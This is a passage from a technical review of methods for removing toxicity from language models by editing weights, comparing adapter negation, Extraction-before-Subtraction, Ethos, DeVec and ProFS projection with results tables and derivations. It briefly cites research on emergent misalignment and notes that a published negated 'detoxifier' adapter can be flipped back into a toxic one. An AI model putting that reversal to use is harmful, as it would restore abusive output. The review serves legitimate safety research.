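The negated LoRA model produced one toxic text in 1,000, or 0.1%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.6%, which is too wide to support calling this a 58-fold reduction. The negated full fine-tune produced 20 toxic texts, and sampling noise is very unlikely to explain the difference between the two. Negated (IA)³ produced 9, and its advantage over full fine-tuning is borderline statistically significant.

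Results also vary between experiments. Ilharco and colleagues got 0.8% from full-model negation, while Zhang and colleagues got 2.0% from nearly the same recipe. Details of training, sampling or scoring can evidently change these rates by a factor of two or more.

LoRA's perplexity rose by only 0.23, less than half of what the selection rule allowed, because λ had already reached the top of the range. The other two models' perplexity rose by almost the full amount allowed.

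The sample texts suggest that the edit may have moved the model away from comment-section writing in general, not only from abuse. Original GPT-2 continues "I don't care if this is controversial" with a quarrel on a web forum. One sample from the negated LoRA moves on to an arts festival with works about resilience and family, and another discusses how to structure a story. Two samples are weak evidence, however. The Detoxify classifier also looks imperfect. It gives a score of 0.96 to a text from the toxic LoRA in which the writer refuses to choose between being progressive and conservative, although nothing in the printed version is abusive.

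### Why the adapters did better

Zhang and colleagues suggest that subtracting an adapter is less likely to disturb unrelated abilities because adapters change far fewer parameters. GPT-2 Large has 774 million parameters, while a rank-8 LoRA on its query and value matrices trains about 1.5 million and (IA)³ trains about 0.28 million.

*LUNE* (2025) offers some support for using a small adapter. It makes models forget facts by training them on negative examples, and it found that LoRA removed the targeted knowledge more successfully than full fine-tuning and preserved more general ability. However, its method doesn't subtract weights, and it didn't target toxicity.

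The GPT-2 table fits the explanation poorly, because training fewer parameters didn't always disturb the model less. (IA)³ trains about a fifth as many parameters as LoRA, yet negating it left more toxicity and higher perplexity. Before negation, toxic fine-tuning raised perplexity on Wikipedia by 0.56 with LoRA and 0.89 with (IA)³, but by only 0.02 with full fine-tuning.

The adapters may instead have learned less toxicity to begin with. They produced 34.3% and 20.5% toxic generations, compared with 50.2% for the fully fine-tuned model. The full model got five passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00001, while the adapters got ten passes at 0.0005. A weaker anti-expert might allow a larger λ before perplexity reaches its limit, but subtracting it should also remove less toxicity at a given λ. On its own, this explanation can therefore account for why LoRA could be subtracted at full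 strength, but not for why so little toxicity remained.

A rough calculation helps separate the two effects. Suppose negation lowers the log-odds of a toxic text by λ times the amount that toxic training raised them. Full fine-tuning raised them by 2.8, so subtracting half of that predicts 1.5% toxic generations, close to the observed 2.0%. LoRA raised them by 2.1, and subtracting all of it predicts 0.7%, compared with an observed 0.1%. For (IA)³, the prediction is 2.5% and the observed figure is 0.9%. The calculation is weak evidence because it treats the share of toxic texts as if it were a single next-token probability. Still, it suggests that the larger λ accounts for a good part of LoRA's lead over full fine-tuning, and that negating either adapter reduced toxic generations more than simple extrapolation would predict.

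Where the adapters act may explain the remainder. The LoRA changed only the query and value matrices of attention, which control what information each position collects from earlier words. It did not change the MLP value matrices, including any vectors in them that promote insults. If this edit can nearly eliminate toxic text for this prompt, a model can stop writing insults while the vectors that promote them are still in its weights.

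Zhang and colleagues say that their full fine-tuning results aren't directly comparable with the adapter results. A fairer test would train all three anti-experts until they were equally toxic, then plot toxicity against perplexity as λ increased. Training LoRAs of several ranks, and placing some of them in the feed-forward blocks, would also help, since the existing comparison changes size, location and training settings at once.

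### Detoxifying an instruction-following model

Zhang and colleagues tried negation on GPT-2, which only continues text, and also on Alpaca-LoRA, a version of LLaMA that learned to follow instructions through a LoRA adapter. An anti-expert for such a model has to follow instructions while being abusive, so its training data must pair instructions with toxic answers.

They built these pairs backwards, taking toxic comments from Civil Comments and asking GPT-4 to guess what instruction could have led to each one. They manually reviewed 103 results and gave them to ChatGPT as examples, five at a time, to produce many more. ChatGPT sometimes refused because the comments were offensive, so they filtered out its refusals. In one pair, a comment insulting someone over the cost of hired consultants became the answer to a neutral question about what criticism the person faced. The final dataset had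 26,792 pairs.

They continued training the Alpaca-LoRA adapter $\theta$ on this dataset to get $\theta_{\text{toxic}}$, then computed

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda(\theta_{\text{toxic}}-\theta) = (1+\lambda)\theta - \lambda\theta_{\text{toxic}}$$

with λ = 0.4. The subtraction inside the brackets is important. The toxic adapter still contains the ability to follow instructions that it inherited from Alpaca-LoRA, and negating the whole adapter would remove that ability too. Subtracting only the *change* aims to keep it.

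When two adapters are combined, the result also depends on how the formula treats $A$ and $B$. Suppose the original adapter has $A = 2$ and $B = 3$, for an effect of 6, and toxic training raises $B$ to 4, for an effect of 8. At λ = 0.4, the new effect should be 6 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2. Applying the formula to each matrix separately gives 2 × 2.6 = 5.2, which is correct here because $A$ didn't change. But using the same weights, 1.4 and −0.4, with AdapterHub's rule, which applies the minus sign only to $B$, gives 3.6 × 2.6 = 9.36, more than the toxic adapter's effect of 8. The rule works for reversing one adapter but can fail badly when combining two. The safe method is to multiply each $BA$ first and then combine the products. AdapterHub offers this as a separate option, using an SVD to split the result back into two thin matrices.

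Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 100 toxic and 100 normal instructions. On the toxic ones, the number of toxic responses fell from 20 to 6, and the average toxicity score fell from 0.321 to 0.158. Neither model gave a toxic response to a normal instruction. The drop in toxic responses is unlikely to be chance, although the remaining rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%. The toxic instructions were often mild, since a Detoxify score above 0.01 was enough to count as toxic. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the model would respond to someone determined to elicit abuse.

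GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of the responses from 1 to 10. The average rose from 6.85 to 7.13 on toxic instructions and fell from 7.87 to 7.63 on normal ones. In a human comparison, the detoxified model won 36 times, lost 24 and tied 40 on toxic instructions, and won 27, lost 31 and tied 42 on normal ones. The gaps between wins and losses are small enough to be chance, and the raters were the researchers, although they saw each pair of responses in random order. They concluded that the edit didn't sacrifice normal performance, but the results are also compatible with a small loss.

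When asked to insult someone on the internet, Alpaca-LoRA produced an insult, while the edited model declined. Zhang and colleagues found this surprising because their toxic dataset contained nothing like a refusal. If toxic training made the model more willing to go along with such requests, negating that change should make it more reluctant, which would partly explain the refusal.

Other responses show what the edit missed or may have removed by accident. Both models answered that Justin Trudeau is not intelligent, which Detoxify scored at only 0.023. When asked for a controversial statement about news reporters, the original model accused them of caring more about ratings than truth, while the edited model made a bland remark about staying competitive. GPT-4 rated the bland remark slightly higher. When asked about a senator's re-election, the original model mentioned her support for women's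 and LGBTQ+ rights, while the edited model praised her in general terms. GPT-4 gave both answers a 9. These are single examples, but in the last two the vaguer answer was rated at least as helpful, so helpfulness ratings may miss this kind of loss.

### Later uses and larger adapters

An adapter is easy to distribute as a small file that users can attach to a model or remove. Zhang and colleagues describe a negated toxic adapter as a plug-in detoxifier. But flipping the sign of $B$ again restores the anti-expert, so anyone who publishes the detoxifier as a separate file has effectively published a toxic adapter as well.

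Like full task vectors, adapters are tied to one architecture. In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) object that task arithmetic needs a new toxic model for every architecture or tokenizer, and a new search for the best λ each time. They train one toxic version of GPT-2 XL, use it to generate text that is likely under the original model but unlikely under the toxic version, and fine-tune other models on that text. To a first approximation, the training gradient of this text points along $-\tau$, so training on it resembles subtracting the toxic task vector. They report reduced toxicity in OPT, Falcon and Llama 2 with one group of settings, but every target model needs training, which negation avoids once the anti-expert exists.

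Recent work on general unlearning treats adapter negation more as a starting point than a finished method. *MAAT* (2026) uses full-strength negation as a baseline. Its own method applies gradient ascent and pruning, subtracts a scaled task vector from $B$, and then trains the adapter again to repair the damage. *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (2026) warns that subtracting several overlapping adapters at once severely degrades what the model was supposed to keep. Neither paper concerns toxicity, but the warning would apply to a developer who trained separate anti-experts for slurs and threats, for example.

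*Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) tests projection against toxicity itself on three fairly recent open model families, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. The adapter evidence from late 2025 uses an older model, Llama-2-7B. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, the anti-experts are adapters of a LoRA variant called DoRA, trained on toxic examples from *RealToxicityPrompts* or from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written texts about social groups in which much of the hostility is implicit. These adapters are not small, since they have rank 256 and cover every linear layer, which comes to roughly 640 million trained parameters, or nearly a tenth of the model.

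Plain task-vector subtraction, presumably using the same adapters, lowered the toxicity figure from 51.4 to 17.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, but only from 79.1 to 73.1 on ToxiGen. It also lowered the average score on four tests of reasoning and knowledge from 35.9 to 31.5. Most of that loss was on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, where accuracy fell from 39.0 to 30.1. The loss fits the fewer-parameters explanation, since the adapter is so large, but the model, training data and tests all differ from those in the GPT-2 experiment. Toxic training on Llama 2 could equally have changed more of the weights that reasoning depends on, in which case a smaller adapter trained on the same text might cause much the same loss.

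## How can the toxic part of a weight change be separated from ordinary language skill?

When Ilharco and colleagues subtract a whole toxic task vector, they also take away some of the grammar, informal style and topical vocabulary that the model learned along with the abuse. It helps to treat the task vector as a sum of two parts:

$$\tau = c + t$$

Here $c$ is everything a model would learn from similar comments that weren't toxic, and $t$ is the rest. Plain negation produces $\theta - \lambda c - \lambda t$, while a developer would prefer $\theta - \lambda t$. The trained weights contain only the total, so separating the parts takes some other evidence about what $c$ looks like. Researchers have used a helpful adapter, a fine-tune on civil text, the size of each change, and a collection of unrelated models. (Projection methods face a similar mixture in sentence vectors and handle it with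 a step called centering.)

### Comparing the toxic adapter with a helpful one

Hu, Li and colleagues introduced Extraction-before-Subtraction in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*. They train two LoRA adapters for LLaMA-7B, an expert and an anti-expert. The expert learns to follow instructions from either Alpaca-GPT4 or WizardLM, and the anti-expert learns from the toxic instruction dataset that Zhang and colleagues built. Even an abusive answer has to be coherent, so Hu and colleagues assume that what the two adapters share is general language skill and that the rest of the anti-expert is toxicity.

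They first multiply out each adapter's $BA$ to get a full matrix of weight changes. They then take the matching rows from the expert and the anti-expert, $v^+$ and $v^-$, and do the following:

1. Divide each row by its length, which leaves two unit vectors, $\hat v^+$ and $\hat v^-$.
2. Add the unit vectors. The sum points halfway between the two rows, and the method treats this as the direction of general skill.
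3. Project $v^-$ onto the halfway direction to get the shared part.
4. Subtract the shared part from $v^-$. The remainder, $\text{Ext}(v^-)$, is supposed to be the toxicity.
5. Subtract λ times the remainder from the expert row, which gives $v' = v^+ - \lambda\,\text{Ext}(v^-)$.

Suppose the expert row is (1, 0), the anti-expert row is (0, 1) and λ is 1. Both rows already have length 1, and their sum is (1, 1). The projection of (0, 1) onto that direction is (0.5, 0.5), so the remainder is (−0.5, 0.5). Subtracting it from the expert row gives (1.5, −0.5).

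The edit made the expert's own component 50% larger, even though the two rows had nothing in common to begin with. The remainder is perpendicular to the halfway direction, not to the expert row. It points partly against the expert, so subtracting it strengthens the expert.

The same thing happens at every angle. If $b$ is the sum of the unit vectors and $\varphi$ is the angle between the rows, then $v^-\cdot b = |v^-|(1+\cos\varphi)$ and $|b|^2 = 2(1+\cos\varphi)$. The shared part is therefore always $\tfrac{1}{2}|v^-|\,b$, and the whole procedure reduces to

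$$v' = v^+ + \frac{\lambda}{2}|v^-|\,\hat v^+ - \frac{\lambda}{2}v^-$$

The method subtracts the anti-expert row at half the stated strength and lengthens the expert row to compensate. It doesn't filter anything out of the anti-expert, so it subtracts any general skill that might appear there but not in the expert in the same proportion as the abuse.

If the two rows have the same length, the formula becomes $v^+ + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(v^+ - v^-)$. Zhang and colleagues had already used this rule, without the factor of 2, to detoxify Alpaca-LoRA. Their anti-expert started from the expert's weights, whereas Hu and colleagues trained theirs separately. The baseline in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* is instead "direct subtraction", which computes $v^+ - \lambda v^-$ and doesn't strengthen the expert. The experiments therefore don't show whether working row by row is better than Zhang and colleagues'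 simpler rule.

The algebra also shows that the edited matrix can be stored as a small adapter, though Hu and colleagues warn that it may be too complex. Lengthening rows doesn't increase a matrix's rank, so combining two rank-16 adapters this way gives a matrix of rank 32 at most, which a LoRA twice as large can store exactly.

### What the LLaMA-7B results show

Hu and colleagues tested the edited models on Zhang and colleagues' 200 instructions, with a Detoxify threshold of 0.8. The second column below shows the share of the anti-expert subtracted, which follows from the formula above and isn't in Hu and colleagues' paper.

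| | Share of anti-expert subtracted | Toxic responses | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-expert alone | | 49.0% | 0.586 |
| **Alpaca-GPT4 expert** | 0 | 12.5% | 0.164 |
| Direct subtraction, λ = 0.4 | 0.4 | 10.0% | 0.135 |
| Extraction-before-Subtraction, λ = 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.0% | 0.126 |
| Extraction-before-Subtraction, λ = 2.0 | 1.0 | 6.0% | 0.108 |
| **WizardLM expert** | 0 | 14.5% | 0.207 |
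| Direct subtraction, λ = 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.0% | 0.201 |
| Extraction-before-Subtraction, λ = 1.0 | 0.5 | 13.5% | 0.195 |
| Extraction-before-Subtraction, λ = 1.4 | 0.7 | 10.5% | 0.169 |

For both experts, the average toxicity score falls steadily as the share subtracted rises, whichever method is used. Hu and colleagues observe that direct subtraction detoxifies slightly better than their method at the same λ. This follows from the formula, since their method subtracts only half as much.

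The differences are small in absolute terms. With the Alpaca-GPT4 expert, toxic responses fell from 25 to 12 out of 200, which is unlikely to be chance. The gap between direct subtraction (20 responses) and the best extraction result (12) could easily be chance if the responses are treated as independent samples. So could the fall from 29 to 21 with the WizardLM expert. A paired test might be more sensitive, because all the models answered the same 200 instructions. But Hu and colleagues seem to have chosen the best λ on those same instructions, which would make the chosen settings look better than they are.

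The clearer advantage of Extraction-before-Subtraction is that the text stays readable after a larger subtraction. They measured 4-gram repetition, the percentage of four-token sequences in a response that had already occurred in it, and excluded any model that averaged 20% or more. In experiments on truthfulness, where the anti-expert had learned to give false answers, direct subtraction produced visibly repetitive text once λ exceeded 0.6. They saw a similar trend for toxicity. When the test question was whether a tortoise or a hare is faster, direct subtraction at λ = 0.6 gave an answer that repeatedly said the tortoise moves slowly and steadily, and at λ = 1.0 the answer broke down completely. Extraction-before-Subtraction gave readable answers at both settings.

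At λ = 2.0, Extraction-before-Subtraction subtracts as much of the anti-expert as direct subtraction does at λ = 1.0. The two edits differ only in the strengthened expert, so the strengthened expert must be what prevents the collapse. Hu and colleagues don't report a run that only scales up the expert. Such a run would show how much of the drop in toxicity also comes from strengthening the expert.

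The repetition benefit was smaller in the other tests. With prefix tuning, a type of adapter that adds a few trained vectors to the model's attention layers, repetition on the toxicity test was 10.9 for the expert, 14.8 after direct subtraction and 12.3 after extraction. In OPT-6.7B, another language model, repetition was already 22.1 for the expert and rose to about 23 after either edit.

With the Alpaca-GPT4 expert at λ = 1.0, subtracting the toxicity anti-expert alone left 9% toxic responses. Subtracting a second anti-expert, for untruthfulness, lowered that to 5% or 7%, depending on which was subtracted first. The differences are small, but if they are real, some of the reduction isn't specific to toxicity. Strengthening the expert twice could explain it.

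### What the edit costs in ability

Hu and colleagues conclude that their method largely preserves a model's fundamental abilities, but their supporting charts show only the untruthfulness edits, at λ = 1.0. The more detailed scores in their appendix, which appear to include the toxicity edits, are less reassuring. These scores average three tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM (school mathematics) and BBH, each in two formats.

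With the Alpaca-GPT4 expert, direct subtraction lowered the average from 25.1 to 24.5. Extraction lowered it to 24.1 at λ = 1.0 and to 22.6 at λ = 2.0, the setting that reduced toxic responses to 6%. Accuracy on GSM with step-by-step reasoning fell from 11.5% to 6.5%, and accuracy on BBH without such reasoning fell from 31.4% to 25.9%. With the WizardLM expert, the average fell from 25.0 to 23.7 after extraction at λ = 1.4 but was 25.1 after direct subtraction.

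The measurements are noisy, since the GSM score comes from 200 problems and the models were poor at mathematics to begin with. But the averages for both experts fall as the subtraction gets stronger, so the results don't support the idea that the extracted part contains little besides toxicity.

### Subtracting two opposite fine-tunes

A more direct way to remove $c$ is to measure it with a second fine-tune. Contrastive weight steering, a method from 2025, fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another copy to show its opposite, then uses the difference between the two weight changes as the direction to add or subtract. For toxicity, the second copy could train on civil comments. If it learns the same general skill $c$, plus some extra politeness $n$, its task vector is $c + n$. Subtracting the difference from the original model gives

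$$\theta - \lambda\big[(c+t)-(c+n)\big] = \theta - \lambda t + \lambda n$$

Subtracting one weight change from another cancels the general language skill they share. Extraction-before-Subtraction also adds a multiple of such a difference when the rows have equal length, but its expert was trained on helpful answers and its anti-expert on abusive comments. Less cancels out because those texts differ in much more than toxicity.

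How well the cancellation works depends on how closely the two sets of text match. *Steering by Influence* (2026) applies the same principle to gradients instead of fine-tuned models. The gradient from a piece of text reflects its words and subject as well as the target concept, so the method gives every prompt two completions, one with the concept and one without. It then rescales each gradient to the same length before averaging so that no example dominates. Two models fine-tuned on ordinary comments lack this pairing, so if the abusive comments are mostly about politics and the civil ones mostly about gardening, the difference between the models will include political vocabulary.

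Researchers have used weight differences for behaviours other than toxicity. *Geometry of Values* (2026) looks for a vector that represents a model's ethical stance and can be reversed. It separates the directions for that stance from the directions for following instructions, then recombines them.

In *Ethos*, Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) tested a method closely related to contrastive weight steering on toxicity. They fine-tuned one adapter on about 23,000 comments from Civil Comments with a toxicity score of zero, and another on an equal number scoring above 0.8. They then added the non-toxic adapter at full strength and subtracted the toxic one with λ = 0.6. The general comment-writing skill, $c$, therefore doesn't cancel exactly, and the resulting model, $\theta + 0.4c + n - 0.6t$, has slightly *more* of it than the original.

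### Filtering a weight change by size

The main proposal in *Ethos* is a filter that comes on top of this. Gao and colleagues first add the non-toxic adapter to the model and run SVD on each weight matrix that the adapters change:

$$W = \sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each term is a small unit of the layer that responds to one input pattern, $v_k$, and writes in one output direction, $u_k$, with strength $s_k$. They then express the toxic weight change $\Delta W$ in terms of the same patterns and directions:

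$$S = U^{\top}\Delta W\,V$$

where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are the $u_k$ and $v_k$. Each entry of $S$ measures how much toxic training strengthened the link between one input pattern and one output direction. The filter sets an entry to zero if it is smaller than 3% of the largest entry, and the researchers rebuild the task vector from what remains. If the largest entry is 1.0, for example, an entry of 0.05 stays and an entry of 0.02 goes.

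Gao and colleagues conjecture that because a pretrained model already has plenty of general knowledge, further training on similar material should hardly change its weights, while unfamiliar material should change them a lot. They therefore treat small weight changes as general knowledge and large ones as toxicity.

They tested the method on three sizes of OPT, generating 200 texts per model from the opening phrase that Ilharco and colleagues chose and using a toxicity threshold of 0.8. Each cell gives the percentage of toxic texts, followed by perplexity on WikiText-103.

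| | OPT-125M | OPT-350M | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.5% / 23.70 | 18.5% / 18.56 | 15.5% / 12.52 |
| Plain negation | 7.5% / 25.73 | 4.0% / 20.26 | 1.0% / 16.65 |
| Non-toxic adapter added, toxic one subtracted | 2.5% / 23.63 | 5.5% / 18.31 | 1.0% / 12.68 |
| The same, with the filter | 0.5% / 23.59 | 3.0% / 18.30 | 0.0% / 12.59 |
| Filter without the non-toxic adapter | no result | no result | 1.5% / 16.60 |

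Almost all the benefit comes from the non-toxic adapter. In OPT-1.3B, adding it lowers perplexity from 16.65 to 12.68, close to the original model's 12.52. The filter lowers it by another 0.09, but has almost no effect without the non-toxic adapter. Gao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the filter needs the adapter to align its directions properly. A simpler reading is that the adapter restores the general skill that negation removes, leaving little for the filter to improve.

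The filter may still help slightly with toxicity. Across the three models, 7 out of 600 texts were toxic with it, compared with 18 without it. But each model had only one run, and it isn't clear why subtracting *less* of the toxic vector should reduce toxicity further.

The comparison is also too harsh on plain negation, because all the edits used λ = 0.6, and Gao and colleagues note that plain negation badly damages OPT-1.3B once λ passes 0.5. A smaller λ might have given it much better perplexity with only slightly more toxicity. They also don't report results for the model with only the non-toxic adapter added, so we don't know how much of the improvement comes from subtraction.

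Their experiment on social bias suggests that the two fine-tunes need to be about equally strong. They trained one GPT-2 adapter on stereotyped sentences and another on matching sentences with the stereotype removed or reversed, a pairing that should be ideal for cancelling the context. But in the largest model, the stereotyped adapter got 120 training steps and the other only 8, and they subtracted the stereotyped adapter at double strength. The gender test includes a score for how often the model prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one. That score fell from 92.8 to 89.2 with plain negation and to 89.4 with both adapters. The weaker adapter was probably too small to cancel much. The filter helped more, raising the score to 90.9.

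Gao and colleagues also detoxified a version of Llama-2-7B that they had trained to follow instructions. At λ = 0.5, toxic responses to the 200 instructions fell from 21 to 12 without the filter and to 10 with it. The unfiltered edit adds an instruction-following adapter and subtracts a toxic one, which Hu and colleagues call direct subtraction. Hu and colleagues saw the text collapse at λ = 1.0, but Gao and colleagues measured a perplexity of 5.27 at that setting, the same to two decimal places as before the edit.

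The two findings may be compatible, because a model can have good perplexity on existing text and still get stuck in loops when it continues its own writing. The two teams used different versions of LLaMA and different learning rates, which could also explain the different results. But if the first explanation is right, the good perplexity scores in *Ethos* don't rule out damage to the text that the edited models generate.

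### Are the largest changes the toxic ones?

The filter's conjecture has some support from research outside toxicity. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. In the insecure-code experiment, removing only the strongest SVD direction reduced the general misbehaviour caused by training to 0.0%, while performance on the coding task fell from 93.9% to 92.3%. In two other experiments, on bad medical advice and politically biased financial advice, the strongest direction accounted for 60% and 63% of the variation in the weight change. The paper interprets this direction as the bad persona and the many weaker directions as the task.

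This is evidence that an unwanted behaviour *can* be the largest part of a weight change, but toxic comments may be different. A pretrained model has already seen a lot of abuse, and OPT-1.3B wrote toxic text 15.5% of the time before any toxic training. By the reasoning in *Ethos*, training on familiar abuse should change the weights only slightly. The largest change could instead come from the shift from general web text to the short, informal style of a comment section.

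A more technical objection comes from *Mitigating Model Merging Conflicts via Knowledge-Aware Task Vector Purification* (2025), which argues that SVD on fine-tuned weights reflects the numerical structure of the matrix and doesn't necessarily find directions that match a task. A direction can be prominent in a weight matrix even if the inputs that would activate it rarely occur. The paper instead combines the weights with statistics about the inputs each layer receives, so that the decomposition favours directions the model uses on relevant text. *Ethos* sorts its components without using the inputs. Those components are perpendicular, but that doesn't guarantee that each one holds a separate kind of knowledge.

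### Comparing toxicity with unrelated models

In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues look for general skill in models that other people have already fine-tuned. Their method, DeVec, assumes that a direction is general if toxic training and training on another task, such as physics problems, both change a layer's output in that direction.

A weight change can alter a layer's output only along certain directions, which SVD finds. If the columns of $U_1$ are those directions for the toxic task vector $W_1$, then the matrix $P_1 = U_1U_1^{\top}$ keeps the part of any vector that lies in their span and removes the rest. If $P_2$ is the matching matrix for the physics model, then applying $P_2$ and then $P_1$, written $P_1P_2$, leaves a vector unchanged only if both weight changes can alter the output in its direction. The product shrinks vectors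 that only one of the weight changes can produce.

Suppose the toxic vector's changes lie along the x and y axes and the physics vector's changes lie along x and z. Only the x direction remains after both projections, so it is the shared direction. A toxic change of (2, 3, 0) then splits into a shared part, (2, 0, 0), and a unique part, (0, 3, 0). The method subtracts only the unique part.

Directions in real models never match perfectly, so the researchers use a threshold. They score each direction by the squared cosine of the angle between the two models' closest directions, and count it as shared if the score is above 0.85, an angle below about 23 degrees. A higher threshold left more general skill in the part they subtracted, and accuracy on other tasks fell sharply. A threshold of 0.8 protected those tasks but left more toxicity.

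They applied the procedure to Llama-2-7B repeatedly, each time comparing the toxic vector with a different checkpoint and removing whatever the two shared. The main text gives the number of checkpoints as seven, but the appendix lists ten. These include several general chat models and models trained on physics problems, clinical notes, questions about the Roman Empire and text in 500 languages. Using the full collection gave the best balance between lower toxicity and preserved ability, while using only two chat models gave the worst.

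This account is incomplete because full fine-tuning usually changes a square weight matrix at least slightly in every output direction. If the toxic vector were compared with such a checkpoint, all of it would count as shared and nothing would be left to subtract. At least one of the checkpoints, Meta's chat model, is presumably a full fine-tune. The researchers probably discarded weak directions first, but the paper describes only the 0.85 threshold, and the result could depend heavily on the cutoff for weak directions.

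### DeVec against Model Surgery

The strongest competitor in their experiments is *Model Surgery* (2024), which uses a linear classifier instead of a toxic fine-tune. It runs toxic and non-toxic text through the model, averages each text's internal vectors at a chosen layer, and trains the classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The classifier gives one direction for toxic text and another for non-toxic text. The method uses these directions to find the rows of the weight matrices most involved in toxicity and edits only those rows. The published version of *Model Surgery* claims to reduce toxicity by up to 90.0% on RealToxicityPrompts and 49.2% on ToxiGen.

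The table shows the comparison on Llama-2-7B. The last column averages four tests of mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and multilingual question answering.

| | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2-7B | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Plain task vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |
| DeVec | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |

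DeVec has two ability scores because the researchers made a separate toxic vector for each benchmark. The table therefore describes two edited models, and it doesn't show that either one does well on both toxicity tests.

DeVec lowers ToxiGen toxicity by 47 points, compared with 6 for plain subtraction, and does less damage to general ability. Plain subtraction lowered BBH scores by about 9 points, while DeVec lowered them by only 1.2 or 2.7. This is the best evidence from any of these methods that separating the toxic vector into parts helps, because DeVec and plain subtraction both start from toxic fine-tuning and differ mainly in what the researchers remove from the vector before subtracting it.

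DeVec's lead over Model Surgery is less certain. It did better on ToxiGen and slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts, with similar general ability. Damirchi and colleagues took the Model Surgery figures from that method's own paper, so small differences in the test procedure could affect the comparison. DeVec reduced the ToxiGen score by 59% of its original value, compared with the 49.2% reduction claimed for Model Surgery. The 47% reduction reported in the DeVec abstract is the fall in percentage points.

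DeVec's toxic vectors may also have an advantage on these tests, since each was trained on the same dataset that supplied the test. Subtracting a vector trained on ToxiGen could remove the style of ToxiGen's machine-written sentences as well as their hostility.

### How each idea of "shared" can fail

A separation method can misclassify harmless skill as toxic and remove it, or misclassify toxicity as general skill and keep it. Removing informal English would be an example of the first mistake. Civil commenters also use slang and sarcasm, so informal English belongs to $c$ and a good method should keep it. None of these studies measured how well the edited models predict civil comments, so the last column below is inferred from how the methods work.

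| Method | What it treats as general skill | Likely effect on informal English |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction-before-Subtraction | The direction halfway between a toxic adapter and an instruction-following one | Partly removed, because the expert learned from polished answers and offers nothing to replace it |
| Opposite fine-tunes | Whatever a model learns from both toxic and civil comments | Mostly kept, if the two sets of comments match in style and topic |
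| The *Ethos* filter alone | Small changes | Removed, if learning the style changed the weights a lot |
| DeVec | Output directions that toxic training has in common with the other checkpoints | Kept only if another checkpoint writes in the same directions, which clinical notes and physics problems are unlikely to do |

Opposite fine-tunes look best on this test because civil comments are the closest available example of $c$. But the subtraction would also weaken non-toxic kinds of language that differ in frequency between the toxic and civil comments, probably including angry but legitimate complaints and friendly swearing.

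The other mistake, keeping toxicity, can happen with Extraction-before-Subtraction because the expert it strengthens is already partly toxic. The Alpaca-GPT4 expert gave toxic responses to 12.5% of the instructions before any editing, and lengthening its rows could amplify that tendency while the subtraction counteracts it. The *Ethos* filter would keep any abuse that the pretrained model had already learned so well that toxic training barely changed the relevant weights.

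DeVec has an unusual version of this problem because it ignores sign when comparing directions. Meta trained its Llama 2 chat model to avoid abusive text. If that training pushed some outputs away from abuse along the same line that toxic training pushed them toward it, DeVec would count the line as shared and leave it in the model. DeVec's collection of checkpoints also includes two "uncensored" chat models, whose training may have made offensive answers more likely. DeVec would also protect anything they learned in common with the toxic vector. Adding checkpoints protects more general skill, but each one could also lead DeVec to keep more of the toxicity.

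## How does projection remove a toxic subspace found from sentence pairs?

Projection uses sentence pairs instead of a task vector, but both mix toxicity with other things. The internal vectors of paired sentences also differ in topic, style and which common word comes next. ProFS, which Uppaal and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 and had earlier called DeTox, tries to remove these other differences before it edits the weights.

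### The procedure

The user supplies matched pairs of sentences (500 in the main experiments), the number of directions to delete, $k$, and the first layer to edit, $L_0$. ProFS then does the following for each layer from $L_0$ to the last:

1. Run every sentence through the model and record its vector at that layer. In an online explainer, Uppaal and colleagues specify the vector at the last token, which is the only position where a model like GPT-2 has taken in the whole sentence.
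2. Subtract each clean sentence's vector from its toxic partner's, and stack the differences as the rows of a table.
3. Average the clean vectors to get $\mu$, and remove every row's component along $\mu$. This is the centering step.
4. Run SVD on the table and keep the $k$ strongest directions, $v_1, \dots, v_k$. They span the toxic subspace.
5. Remove everything that the layer's MLP value matrix writes along those directions.

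If $X^+$ and $X^-$ are the tables of toxic and clean vectors and $W$ is the value matrix, the whole calculation is

$$T = (X^+ - X^-)\left(I - \frac{\mu\mu^\top}{\|\mu\|^2}\right), \qquad P = \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i v_i^\top, \qquad W_{\text{edited}} = (I-P)\,W$$

where the $v_i$ are the right singular vectors of $T$. (These are not the value vectors, which are the columns of $W$.)

Suppose a model's internal vectors had only three numbers and the researcher had two pairs:

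| | Toxic sentence | Clean sentence | Difference | After centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (7, 1, 6) | (4, −3, 4) | (3, 4, 2) | (3, 4, 0) |
| Pair 2 | (2, 11, 5) | (−4, 3, 4) | (6, 8, 1) | (6, 8, 0) |

The average of the clean vectors is (0, 0, 4), so centering sets the third entry of each difference to zero. The two resulting rows lie on one line, and SVD returns the unit vector along it, $v$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

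If one column of the value matrix is $w$ = (1, 2, 3), its component along $v$ is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 times $v$, or (1.32, 1.76, 0), leaves (−0.32, 0.24, 3), which is perpendicular to $v$. In GPT-2 medium, the edit does this to all 4,096 columns of each value matrix it changes.

Editing the columns has the same effect as filtering the matrix's output. If $h$ is the list of multipliers that the keys produce, the matrix outputs $Wh$, and filtering that gives $(I-P)(Wh) = [(I-P)W]h$, so the filter can be built into the weights.

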